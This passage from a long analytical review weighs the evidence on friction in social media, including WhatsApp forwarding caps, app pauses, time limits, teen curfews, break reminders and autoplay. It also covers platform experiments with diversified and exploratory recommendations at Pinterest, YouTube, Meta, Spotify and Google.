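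Average daily users rose from 187 million to 192 million that quarter. To notice a small loss during that growth, Twitter must have had something to compare against, perhaps a group of users left on the old version. If so, it ran a randomised test of these changes and never published it.

### WhatsApp's forwarding caps

On Twitter, friction that reduces reposts also changes the ranking system's data, so the effect of the friction is hard to separate from the algorithm's response to it. WhatsApp has no ranked feed. Messages appear in a chat in order of arrival and spread beyond it only if someone forwards them, so any effect of a forwarding limit must come from the friction itself.

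WhatsApp has tightened its limit several times.

| Date | Number of chats a user could forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| Original limit | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 everywhere |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages already forwarded many times, 5 for others |

In 2018, WhatsApp limited forwarding in India to five chats, a stricter limit than elsewhere, after a series of lynchings that followed rumours on the app. Fortune (2018) reported that WhatsApp also removed a button for quickly forwarding photos and videos in India. The limits began as a test. After six months, WhatsApp (2018) extended the five-chat limit to everyone, saying it had significantly reduced forwarding worldwide.

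The limits apply to each act of forwarding, so they make mass forwarding tedious but don't prevent it. Someone determined to reach twenty chats can forward the message four times, or twenty times if many people have already forwarded it.

When WhatsApp announced the one-chat limit, it said that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%. This is a large effect for limits that most people would seldom have noticed, since they don't affect someone who forwards a joke to two friends. The reduction must have come from people who used to forward to many chats at once, and from people further down the chain who never received the message to pass on.

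The figure for the one-chat limit is larger still. Three weeks after WhatsApp introduced it on 7 April 2020, highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to a company statement quoted in The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70% following introduction of forwarding* (2020). This percentage covers only messages that had already been forwarded many times, and WhatsApp didn't say what proportion of all messages they were. Some of the fall could also have been a return to normal, because the limit began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people were probably forwarding far more than usual.

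Even so, 70% is a much bigger change than any of the prompts produced, and a calmer news cycle is unlikely to explain most of it. Most people who are prompted to reconsider go ahead anyway, whereas under the cap a message stays in one chat instead of five unless the sender takes further action.

Nobody can tell how much of the missing material was false, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. The app can mark a message as forwarded many times, but the company can't see its contents, as MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) points out. WhatsApp noted that people also forward useful information, funny videos and memes. A 70% fall could include many accurate messages about the virus.

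The best clue to what goes viral in private chats comes from public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join. A Brazilian fact-checking agency examined the 61 most-shared images in a set of political groups and found that only 10% were true. If viral messages in private chats were similar, a limit on them would mostly affect falsehoods, but political groups during an election campaign are unlikely to resemble family chats.

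WhatsApp published nothing about time spent on the app or users leaving. It has kept the limits and made them stricter, which suggests that any loss was tolerable. It also presented the limits as a way of keeping the app private and personal, so a fall in mass forwarding was consistent with its stated aim. Twitter's business depended much more on people spreading posts widely.

### Does a cap stop a message or only delay it?

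Researchers can copy the structure of WhatsApp's public groups and simulate a rumour spreading through them, though they can't experiment on its private chats. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined thousands of political groups in India and hundreds in Brazil and Indonesia, and recorded who belonged to which groups in the months around each country's election. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users.

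The researchers used a model from the study of epidemics. The simulation starts with one randomly chosen person who has a false message. That person may forward it to some of their groups, up to the cap, and everybody in those groups counts as exposed. At each later step, an exposed person has a chance (10% in the main version) of becoming a spreader, who may also forward the message. They compared caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

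In every case the message eventually reached everyone. The lower caps slowed it down, most of all in India's larger network, but de Freitas Melo and colleagues put the delay at a factor of ten in their results and at up to a factor of a hundred in their conclusions. They say that limits on forwarding can delay misinformation but can't block it, and that a sufficiently viral message still spreads quickly.

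In the main version of the model, users never lose interest in a message, and the simulation runs until every user has become a spreader. Any cap above zero can therefore only delay the spread, so the finding that caps can't stop a message is less informative than it sounds.

A second version gives each message a limited lifetime. With a cap of five, a message that circulated for 100 steps reached more than half of the users in all three countries, and one that lasted 150 steps reached nearly all of them. This version could have shown whether a cap prevents people from ever seeing a message, but the researchers ran it only with the cap at five, so the results don't show how many people the same message would have reached with a cap of 20.

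Their data on real images suggest that a long enough delay could be almost as effective as a block for short-lived messages. Of the images that appeared at least twice, 80% had disappeared from the groups within two days. If a cap makes a message take ten days to cross a network instead of one, and people forget it after two, most people will never see it.

The delay may not be long enough, however. De Freitas Melo and colleagues also ran the model with time measured in minutes, using the gaps they had observed between postings of the same image. In India, even with the cap at five, 60% of users were exposed within 200 minutes in one version of the timing. Images there reappeared unusually fast, apparently because some accounts were posting automatically. In Brazil, a message took about two days to turn half of the users into spreaders, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to turn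 80% of them into spreaders.

The simulation could understate the effect of a cap, because a limit of five groups restricts only people who belong to more than five of the groups in the data, and most users belonged to just a few. Real users also forward messages to friends and private groups, so a real limit would restrict them more often. But those private chats also give messages more ways to spread, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on how far messages can travel.

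They did not test a cap of one chat. In their model, it would restrain everyone who belonged to two or more groups, so it should slow messages much more than a cap of five. They recommended a temporary "quarantine" on suspicious users and content, which is close to WhatsApp's later policy. WhatsApp can't identify suspicious content in encrypted messages, so it used how many times people had forwarded a message instead.

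That choice has a drawback if a delay is meant to give corrections time to spread. The same one-chat limit will apply to a correction that becomes popular enough to reach the people who saw the original rumour.

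## Experiments with pauses, time limits and autoplay

Forwarding caps restrict what people send to others. Friction can also slow people's own consumption, for instance by making it harder to open an app or keep scrolling. These measures usually aim to reduce active time, but a reduction doesn't prove that anyone benefited. People may spend the time on another app or device instead, or use an app less without feeling or sleeping any better. People who volunteer for an experiment because they want to cut down will also probably respond more than others would.

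The measures differ in when they interrupt people and how hard it is to carry on.

| Measure | What happens | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before opening | The phone makes the user wait a few seconds | Wait, then press "continue" |
| Limit set in advance | The app closes after a chosen number of minutes | Override the limit, at once or after a delay |
| Break reminder | A message appears after a long stretch of scrolling | Press "dismiss" |
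| No autoplay | The next video doesn't start by itself | Press "next" |
| Page break | The feed stops after a fixed number of posts | Load the next page |

### A pause before an app opens

People install the phone app one sec to interrupt their own habits, and they choose which apps it covers. When they try to open one of these apps, one sec makes them wait, by default through a six-second breathing exercise, and then lets them continue or go back.

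In a six-week field experiment, 280 users of the app one sec gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. Together these changes reduced openings by 57%. That figure appears to be based on the assumption that every first-week attempt would have gone through without one sec. If so, for every 100 attempts in the first week, there were 63 in the sixth, of which about 43 went through. But people may install such an app when their use is unusually heavy, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

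A separate online experiment with 500 people used video clips to test the parts of the pause. The option to cancel reduced viewing the most. The wait also reduced viewing, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, examined the records of 1,039 existing users of the one sec app, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Users cancelled 33% of attempts overall, but this share shrank over time. Some said they now opened an app only when they had a reason to. Another said he had got used to the wait and it no longer stopped him as much. Facebook and Twitter found the same habituation with their prompts.

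The records can't show which explanation is more common. The researchers recruited people through a banner inside one sec, so they missed anyone who had already stopped using it. The study also had no control group, and one sec's developer is a co-author.

About 27% of users had at least one gap of two days or more in their records. Haliburton and colleagues treat these gaps as breaks from one sec and infer that use went up during them, because attempts were frequent just before and just after. But a gap could mean that someone had stayed off Instagram for those days. Each gap also begins and ends with an attempt by definition, so some clustering of attempts at its edges is inevitable.

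One sec records use of only the apps the user has chosen, so its data can't show whether people moved to something else. In the six-week experiment, participants reported that they spent less time on the chosen apps and were more satisfied with how they used them. That is encouraging, but it is a much narrower benefit than better mental health.

### Limits that people set in advance

The best experiment on time limits is in *Digital Addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021). They analysed data from 1,933 American adults with Android phones, whom they recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. Everyone installed an app that recorded phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app on their phone.

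The limits were harder to undo than those built into iPhones and Android phones, which users can override immediately. Any change took effect only the next day. When people reached a limit, most had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes to get more time, depending on a second random assignment. Some could get more time without waiting, and others couldn't get any.

This delay is the main difference between a limit and a reminder. Someone who decides in the morning to spend 30 minutes on Instagram may want another 20 by the evening. They can dismiss a reminder and keep scrolling, whereas a limit with a delay makes their earlier decision somewhat harder to override.

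Access to time limits reduced use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect declined only slightly during that time. Although participants weren't paid to set limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The 22 minutes is an average across all the delays, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depended on making people wait.

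These participants were volunteers, but many did not want to cut down. At the start, 34% said they were not at all interested in setting limits and 42% said they used their phones the right amount. The surveys also guided participants in setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a platform that merely offered the feature. The app recorded only phone use, so time moved to a laptop would have counted as a reduction.

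Weaker measures have had less impressive results. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports that, in an experiment with built-in iPhone features that were easy to opt out of, old patterns of use began to return after a few days. Wellspent, another app, lets people set limits and shows a full-screen message when they reach one. In a randomised trial reported in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, Wellspent reduced time on people's most problematic social media apps. It also reduced problematic smartphone use, but not problematic social media use or people's doubts about their ability to control it. The experiments recruited different people and measured different things, so the ease of dismissing a message may only partly explain the difference in results.

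### Limits that somebody else sets

People can ignore an instruction to use social media less, so it is not a form of friction. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues with more than 870 young adults. The researchers asked some participants to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most exceeded the limit, even with daily reminders, and their mental health did not improve.

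In the first three experiments, 644 people sent in weekly screenshots of their iPhone usage records. At the start, they used social media for nearly three hours a day. Those asked to keep their top three apps to 30 minutes a day cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day over three weeks. Self-set limits reduced use by a similar amount, 22 minutes, so the experiments are better evidence on the effects of modest cuts than on the effects of a 30-minute daily limit that people actually keep to. In an influential 2018 experiment with a similar cap, students became less lonely, but they used social media for only about an hour a day to begin with.

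Dolan also describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 randomised studies, which found that restricting social media use modestly improved well-being on average. Other reviews found an effect near zero.

The most relevant evidence on curfews for teenagers is weaker. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the British government's technology department, DSIT, commissioned interviews with 309 people aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a one-month trial in May 2026. The trial tested three restrictions, each in a separate group: 15 minutes a day per app, no social media between 9pm and 7am, and no social media apps at all. A fourth group changed nothing.

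Teenagers under the curfew reported the most consistent improvements in sleep, and many families kept it after the trial. But daytime use barely changed, and many teenagers scrolled more before 9pm or after 7am. The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance. Some teenagers who lost the apps altogether switched to laptops, browsers and old phones. WhatsApp and YouTube remained available to everyone, so teenagers could use those instead.

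The trial doesn't establish that the curfew improved sleep. The researchers took families' preferences into account when forming the groups, some families then followed another group's rules, and nobody measured sleep or phone use directly. The trial period also included a school holiday with good weather.

In July 2026 the UK government announced an overnight curfew as a default setting for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Reuters' *UK plans default midnight social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds* (2026). The curfew is voluntary and lasts six hours from midnight, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026). It starts three hours later than the one in the trial and would make no difference to a teenager who is already asleep. Families in the trial had also agreed to take part, whereas a teenager who dislikes the default can switch it off.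 One advantage of a default over a reminder is that people who never open their settings will keep it.

### Break reminders and endless scrolling

TikTok and Instagram offer messages that suggest a break. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared a similar pop-up with two kinds of gradual friction. They recruited Android users in Britain and the United States through a paid survey site and followed them for seven days. Whenever someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without stopping, an app responded at random with the pop-up, more and more dark spots over the screen, or increasingly strong vibration.

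The median time to stop scrolling was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first spots appeared. The pop-up had the shortest time even though it was the easiest to dismiss. The vibrations and spots could hardly have worked as fast, because they built up gradually from an almost imperceptible start. Nine-tenths of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds of a three-and-a-half-minute sequence.

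It's also unclear how much any of the three reduced scrolling, because every session that reached 15 minutes included one of them, and some people would have stopped at about that point anyway. The payments may also have distorted behaviour. Participants earned 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only after they had scrolled for 15 minutes and then stopped. The pop-up would have been the clearest signal that a paid questionnaire was available.

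After each of the three measures, between 12% and 15% of people were scrolling again within five minutes. The true figure is probably higher, because the app counted a return only if the new session also reached 15 minutes. Of the 214 people who completed the study, the analysis covers the 104 who experienced all three measures, so it leans towards heavy scrollers. Impulsive participants rated the pop-up the most effective, perhaps because it was a plain instruction to stop.

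*Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, used a pop-up modelled on the platforms' own reminders, and people took an average of three and a half minutes to stop. A few very long sessions can raise an average far above the median, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Meinhardt and colleagues add that sleepy people in the earlier study were more willing to accept a reminder but less likely to act on it, which suggests that reminders may work less well at bedtime.

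A page break would interrupt people earlier and more often than a reminder, but there is little evidence on its effects. Meinhardt and colleagues summarise a test in which researchers switched off attention-capturing features, including endless scrolling, and found 21% less distraction. Because the test removed other features too, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing endless scrolling. In another test, people had to interact with each post before moving to the next. They said they paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating. A break every 20 or 50 posts would be much less tiresome, but it might also have a much smaller effect.

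### Switching off autoplay

Netflix starts the next episode of a series about five seconds after the last one ends unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) randomly assigned 76 regular American viewers to keep autoplay on or switch it off for 10 to 17 days. The study used Netflix's own viewing records, which also covered the six months before it began.

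Compared with the control group, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, had sessions that were 17.6 minutes shorter, and took 24 seconds longer between videos. Their sessions had previously averaged 56 minutes.

Both groups watched more than they had before the study, possibly because taking part put Netflix on their minds. The 21-minute difference reflects a smaller increase in the group without autoplay, not a drop below people's usual viewing. The result for session length is more convincing, because sessions became shorter in that group and stayed about the same in the control group.

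Some of the lost minutes may also have been playback that nobody was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep or as background noise, and autoplay keeps playing episodes after a viewer falls asleep. The records don't show whether viewers were asleep or paying attention, and the study didn't measure sleep or well-being.

Few of these people were trying to cut down. Before the experiment, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the one sec studies of what would happen if a company switched off autoplay for everyone. It is less clear how well the results apply to TikTok, where people usually swipe to reach the next video.

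Turning off autoplay didn't significantly change the time between Netflix sessions, so there was no sign that people came back less readily. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring retention, but it covers less than three weeks and only 38 people without autoplay. One sec users, by contrast, also tried to open their chosen apps less often. The difference makes sense because one sec interrupts the decision to open an app, while autoplay matters only once someone has started watching.

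### Is less use a benefit or a loss?

If one of these measures cuts someone's use by half an hour a day, the cut can be seen as a loss of something they valued, since they were always free to stop and didn't, or as an escape from a habit they would not have chosen.

Allcott and colleagues distinguish habits from self-control problems. With a habit, using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, which could also be true of reading novels. A person with a self-control problem uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Only a self-control problem gives a clear reason to think people would be better off using the app less.

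When surveyed, over half of the participants said they used their phones too much, and on average these people wanted to cut their use by 34%. But people may say this because it sounds responsible, so the researchers also asked them to make choices involving money.

In one set of choices, people with access to limits could keep them for another three weeks or give them up for various sums. On average, they were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep them. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts only themselves. The limits reduced app use by about 7.7 hours over three weeks, so participants valued them at roughly 55 cents per hour avoided. The researchers told everyone that their choices might count, but carried out the choices of only 0.2% of participants.

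Another test used a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people reduced their use. Participants compared the bonus with a fixed payment equal to what they expected to earn from it. Although the fixed payment required no effort, 24% valued the bonus more highly and said they wanted the incentive to cut down.

People who received the bonus used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day while it lasted, 19 fewer in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. The first reduction suggests that much of their use was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them, though not that it was worthless. The later reductions are evidence of habit, because the payments had stopped.

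The effects on well-being were mixed. People with limits or the bonus were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them mindlessly. According to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 summary of the research, lower use modestly improved overall well-being. In the original paper, the gain was in the bonus group and came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

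Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that limits saved because the model also includes the habits that build up when people overuse the apps. The model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so the true share could be higher. By this estimate, though, people would have chosen to spend more than two-thirds of the time even without self-control problems. A measure that halved everybody's use would also cut some of this time, and people already content with their use would have the most to lose.

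Netflix viewers were similarly divided. About half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. A default that viewers can easily change would suit both groups better than a ban on autoplay.

These choices all reflect how much people value their own use while everyone else's stays the same. Teenagers in the British trial felt cut off partly because their friends were still making plans on Snapchat. If the whole class had been offline, the plans might have moved elsewhere and the teenagers might have felt less cut off. The Born in Bradford IRL trial is designed to test this by restricting social media for entire school classes.

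## Platforms' own tests of more varied recommendations

Platforms have a commercial reason to vary their feeds, because people tire of near-identical posts. Unlike pauses and time limits, a more varied feed also doesn't interrupt people. Companies therefore run their own tests of variety, and some lasted long enough to show effects that a short experiment would have missed.

### How a platform enforces variety

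Ordinary ranking scores each item separately, so if someone enjoys a video about baking bread, the ten highest-scoring videos may all be about bread.

The simplest remedy is a rule that the platform applies after ranking, such as a limit of two items in a row on the same topic. If a third would follow, the platform instead shows the highest-ranked item on another topic. The rule is easy to apply, but it inserts that item even if it is a poor video, and it sets the same limit for someone who wants to watch ten bread videos as for everyone else. In *CAViaR*, a paper from Meta, Mahajan, Palnitkar and colleagues (2023) argue that such rules can't capture users' preferences or balance variety against relevance.

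A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of items by quality and dissimilarity together. Each item has a quality score, usually based on predicted engagement, and each pair of items has a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. The score for two items with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ is

Score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose item A has a quality of 1.0. Item B has a quality of 0.9 and a similarity to A of 0.9. Item C has a quality of 0.7 and a similarity to A of 0.1.

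| Pair | Squared qualities, multiplied | 1 − s² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.154 |
| A and C | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.485 |

The platform shows A and C, even though B is better than C when each is judged alone. It would have shown B instead of C if B's similarity to A had been below about 0.63.

*Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022), a survey of these methods, explains the formula geometrically. Each item is represented by an arrow whose length is its quality, and similar items point in similar directions. The score is the square of the area of the parallelogram with the two arrows as sides, so long arrows that point in different directions score highest. For larger sets, the score is the square of a volume, calculated as the determinant of a table built from the items' qualities and similarities.

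There are more than a quintillion ways to choose ten items from 300, so platforms usually build the list one item at a time, adding whichever raises the score most. But then every user with no history gets the same first list. To avoid this, the public culture app pass Culture draws its lists partly at random, with better lists more likely to be drawn, according to *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025).

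A DPP can produce a lot of variety or very little, depending on how the platform sets it. If the platform in the example raised every quality score to the fourth power, the pair A and B would score 0.082 and the pair A and C 0.057, so the near-duplicate would be chosen. Outsiders who know only that a company uses a DPP therefore know little about how varied its feed is.

Pinterest, an app on which people save images, used a DPP from 2021 and replaced it in early 2025. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, describes the newer method. The method fills the feed from the top down, compares each candidate with the images just above it, and lowers the candidate's score if those images already show too much of the same kind of thing. This takes less computation than a DPP, so Pinterest can judge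 similarity on more grounds, including the images' appearance, their captions and whether the same people save them.

The newer method also penalizes clusters of images that Pinterest considers a quality risk. For each risky image already placed nearby, the next one's penalty rises by 1 divided by the distance between them. A risky image directly above adds 1, and another three places up adds a third. Pinterest had usually filtered out such images entirely, which sometimes made the feed worse when there was nothing good to replace them.

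### Gains that take weeks to appear

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, tested a determinantal point process on YouTube's live homepage. They trained it on examples of users' preferences, because a definition of variety that doesn't match what users notice can easily make recommendations seem worse. They report "substantial" short-term and long-term increases in engagement.

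A lasting rise in engagement suggests that the benefit wasn't just novelty, but it doesn't show that people were more satisfied or visited more often. The result also comes from a recommender that is now eight years old.

Meta's test came closer to measuring return visits. Mahajan and colleagues built a model that estimates how much a lack of variety lowers a person's interest in each video and adjusts the video's score accordingly. On Facebook Watch, Facebook's video section, engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of daily users by 1.5%. However, some of the extra daily users could have been people who would have opened Facebook anyway and went to Watch instead of another section.

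At Pinterest, He and colleagues ran the opposite test by switching off the step that diversifies the feed. People saved more images on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than people with the normal feed, and their sessions were shorter. In a separate test of removing the determinantal point process (DPP), an algorithm for selecting varied items, a measure of time spent viewing images fell by more than 2% after the first week. The loss might have continued to grow, because the ranking model also learns from people's reactions to the repetitive feed and then shows them more of the same content.

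Based on the first day alone, more variety appeared to reduce saves on Pinterest. The post doesn't report sample sizes or how many people stopped using the app, although He and colleagues say that visually repetitive content probably makes people less likely to return.

Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), mentions in passing that past experiments with greater variety reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. This needn't contradict the later post, because removing all deliberate variety and adding more could both hurt if the feed already had about the right amount. The experiments with greater variety may also have ended before any benefit appeared.

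The main experiment in *Save, Revisit, Retain* involved 24 million users and improved long-term retention. Pinterest did this by favouring recommendations that lead people to come back to content, not by making the feed more varied. Its recent work also includes one published test of variety, but that test reports saves and time spent rather than retention.

### Personalisation and narrower listening

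Spotify has better public data on how recommendations affect the range of things people choose. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment from April and May 2019 with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had played a podcast on Spotify before. Each user saw a row of ten podcasts to try. For the treated group, a model picked the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

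Personalisation increased podcast listening by 28.9%, from about 77 podcasts per 1,000 users to 99. The relative increase was large because few people listened to podcasts at all. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played none.

Among people who played at least one podcast, variety across categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't causal, because personalisation attracted extra listeners, so the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever row of recommendations they saw, and found that the variety score fell by 0.07. That is like going from an even split between two categories to a split of about 68 to 32.

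Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another. If two people both listen to comedy and news, and then one switches to only comedy and the other to only news, each has a narrower range and they have less in common. The effect on individuals extended slightly beyond the recommended row. In other parts of the app, such as search, people in the personalised group played about 10% more podcasts, and individual listeners' variety was 3.3% lower.

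This narrowing is limited evidence about people's range, because those whom personalisation persuaded to listen played only about 1.5 podcasts each. The score also depends on category labels. Someone who plays a single podcast scores zero if it is labelled only "Comedy", but appears to have varied tastes if it is also labelled "True Crime". Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall in the score came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

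In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how different each user's songs were from one another. Users with more varied listening were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers. Listening was more varied when people chose the music themselves, and those who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on recommendations.

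These links come from observing users, so they don't show that variety keeps people subscribed. Someone who loves music will probably explore more genres and also be slower to cancel. A family sharing one account would show varied listening and have several reasons to keep the account. People might also put more effort into exploring because they already expect to stay subscribed.

People had sought out the variety that Anderson and colleagues linked to algorithm-free listening. Even if that kind of variety keeps people subscribed, a platform that inserts unfamiliar songs into a playlist might get more skipped songs without keeping more subscribers. Spotify could test this by increasing variety for a random group and counting cancellations over several months. The podcast experiment wasn't such a test, because it randomised personalisation and lasted two weeks.

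### Exploration and the size of the catalogue

A feed also narrows when the ranking system rarely shows untested videos. A video with no history gets a cautious prediction and few views, so the system never collects enough data to show whether people would have liked it. Engineers use "exploration" to mean deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain. Unlike a diversity constraint, which makes one person's feed less repetitive, exploration increases the number of videos that can reach an audience.

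Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied the effect of trying out new videos on users of a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Ordinary randomised tests often show this kind of exploration having no effect or reducing engagement, partly because its benefits spread beyond the treated group. If 5% of users try out new videos and help some of them take off, the other 95% can watch those videos too. Any loss of engagement from the trials falls only on the 5%, so comparing the two groups understates the benefit of exploration.

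The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users. A treated group with 5% of users, for example, could see only its own 5% of videos, and the control group had a separate set. The treated group's feed reserved some places for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had collected a certain number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places, and the researchers counted only its performance after that point.

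With exploration, 58.5% more videos got more than 1,000 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, 53.8% more videos got more than 10 million. Creators in the treated group responded by making more videos that found an audience.

Su and colleagues tested whether a larger catalogue helps viewers by hiding a random share of all videos from each treated user for four weeks. This reduced the number of "satisfied daily active users", meaning people who used the platform that day and whom a model predicted to be satisfied. The drop was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over time. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would have the opposite effect.

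That inference is plausible but uncertain, because hiding videos at random removes some that a viewer would have loved, while exploration mostly adds videos that nobody has found yet. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may hold only over a certain range and that the benefit of a bigger catalogue may level off.

They also tested a gentler form of exploration, in which the system replaces each predicted score with a random draw from a range of plausible scores. Suppose the model gives one video a 60% chance of being watched to the end, give or take 2 points, and a second video a 50% chance, give or take 20. Ordinary ranking always places the first video higher. If the draws follow bell curves with those margins as standard deviations, the second video ranks higher about 31% of the time.

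In a six-week test, people with this system reacted positively to videos on 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. This is some of the best evidence that broader interests and continued use can increase together. It doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the system also showed fresher videos, which Su and colleagues say the platform's users prefer.

### Ranking by quality as well as reactions

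Companies have also learned about retention by demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. The paper reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with a chronological feed. Participants generally believed that adding measures of quality to the ranking increases retention further, even though high-quality posts often get fewer reactions.

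The public evidence for this belief is a few tests with the same pattern as Pinterest's. YouTube, for example, decided in 2012 to rank videos partly by how long people watched them. YouTube says in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that views immediately fell by 20%.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest removes its variety step | Saves rise on the first day | Saves fall by the second week |
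| YouTube adds watch time to its ranking | Views fall by 20% | Retention rises |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time has recovered and grown after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a test group | Posts seen rise by about 0.4% after one month | Activity is lower after two years |

Only the Pinterest test involved variety, and the tests measured different things, but in each case the early result was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues say that the tests companies use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. If the companies had stopped then, most of these changes would have looked like mistakes, and Facebook's would have looked like an improvement. Companies often keep a group of users on an older version for six to twelve months, but usually to judge a whole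 team's work rather than a single change.

Platforms also ask people about individual posts and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were predicted to say they were worth their time, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. The predictions can also be weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is a reason for some caution about Google's count of "satisfied" users.

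KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), an expert report from a Georgetown University institute, argues that people shouldn't have to choose between today's default feeds and a chronological one, because platforms could rank for long-term value to users. The tests in the table support the commercial case for doing this. But wanting users to return in a year gives a company no particular reason to reduce their dislike of the other political party.

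### Variety of what?

*What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) discusses the many meanings of "diversity" in media. People arguing about feeds often confuse four of them: variety of topic, source, genre and political viewpoint. A feed can have plenty of one and none of another. For example, ten posts on different subjects might all come from the same author, ten newspapers might all carry the same story, and a comedy clip, an interview and a documentary might all support the same candidate.

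Pinterest's method mainly varies subject and appearance, Spotify measured podcast categories, and Google counted topics. X's penalty for repeated posts by one author increases the variety of sources. None of this shows whether people saw more political viewpoints, though Holtz and colleagues suggest applying their approach to content with ideological labels.

An automatic diversity rule could reduce the variety of viewpoints. Two posts that take opposite sides on abortion share a subject and many words, so a system that compares text may treat them as near-duplicates and show only one. A system that compares who likes each post would probably treat them as very different. A determinantal point process (DPP) uses the same formula in both cases, so which posts it drops depends on the similarity measure.

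The audit of Twitter's 2023 feed and the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources suggest that showing people more opposing views wouldn't necessarily reduce hostility. But some variety measures are meant to reduce harm. TikTok spaces out repeated themes to stop a troubling subject from filling someone's feed. Pinterest's clustering penalty has a similar purpose, but the company published no figures on whether it reduced anyone's distress or exposure to harmful images. A Bluesky feed applies the idea to political talk by limiting how much extreme users can dominate.

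Another approach is to measure variety in a post's audience. Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments tended to be much better when people of different politics reacted to them. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more respectful language. Ranking by this signal promotes posts with broad approval, so it is closer to a change in the score than to a diversity constraint, and the resulting feed could be quite uniform.

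Longer sessions are also hard to interpret, because a varied feed could make people want to watch more or, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, just make the app harder to put down. Someone who would have got bored after twenty similar videos might be glad to see something new, or might have been better off getting bored and stopping. Retention helps distinguish these two cases only if people correctly judge what a visit is worth to them.

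### What companies choose to publish

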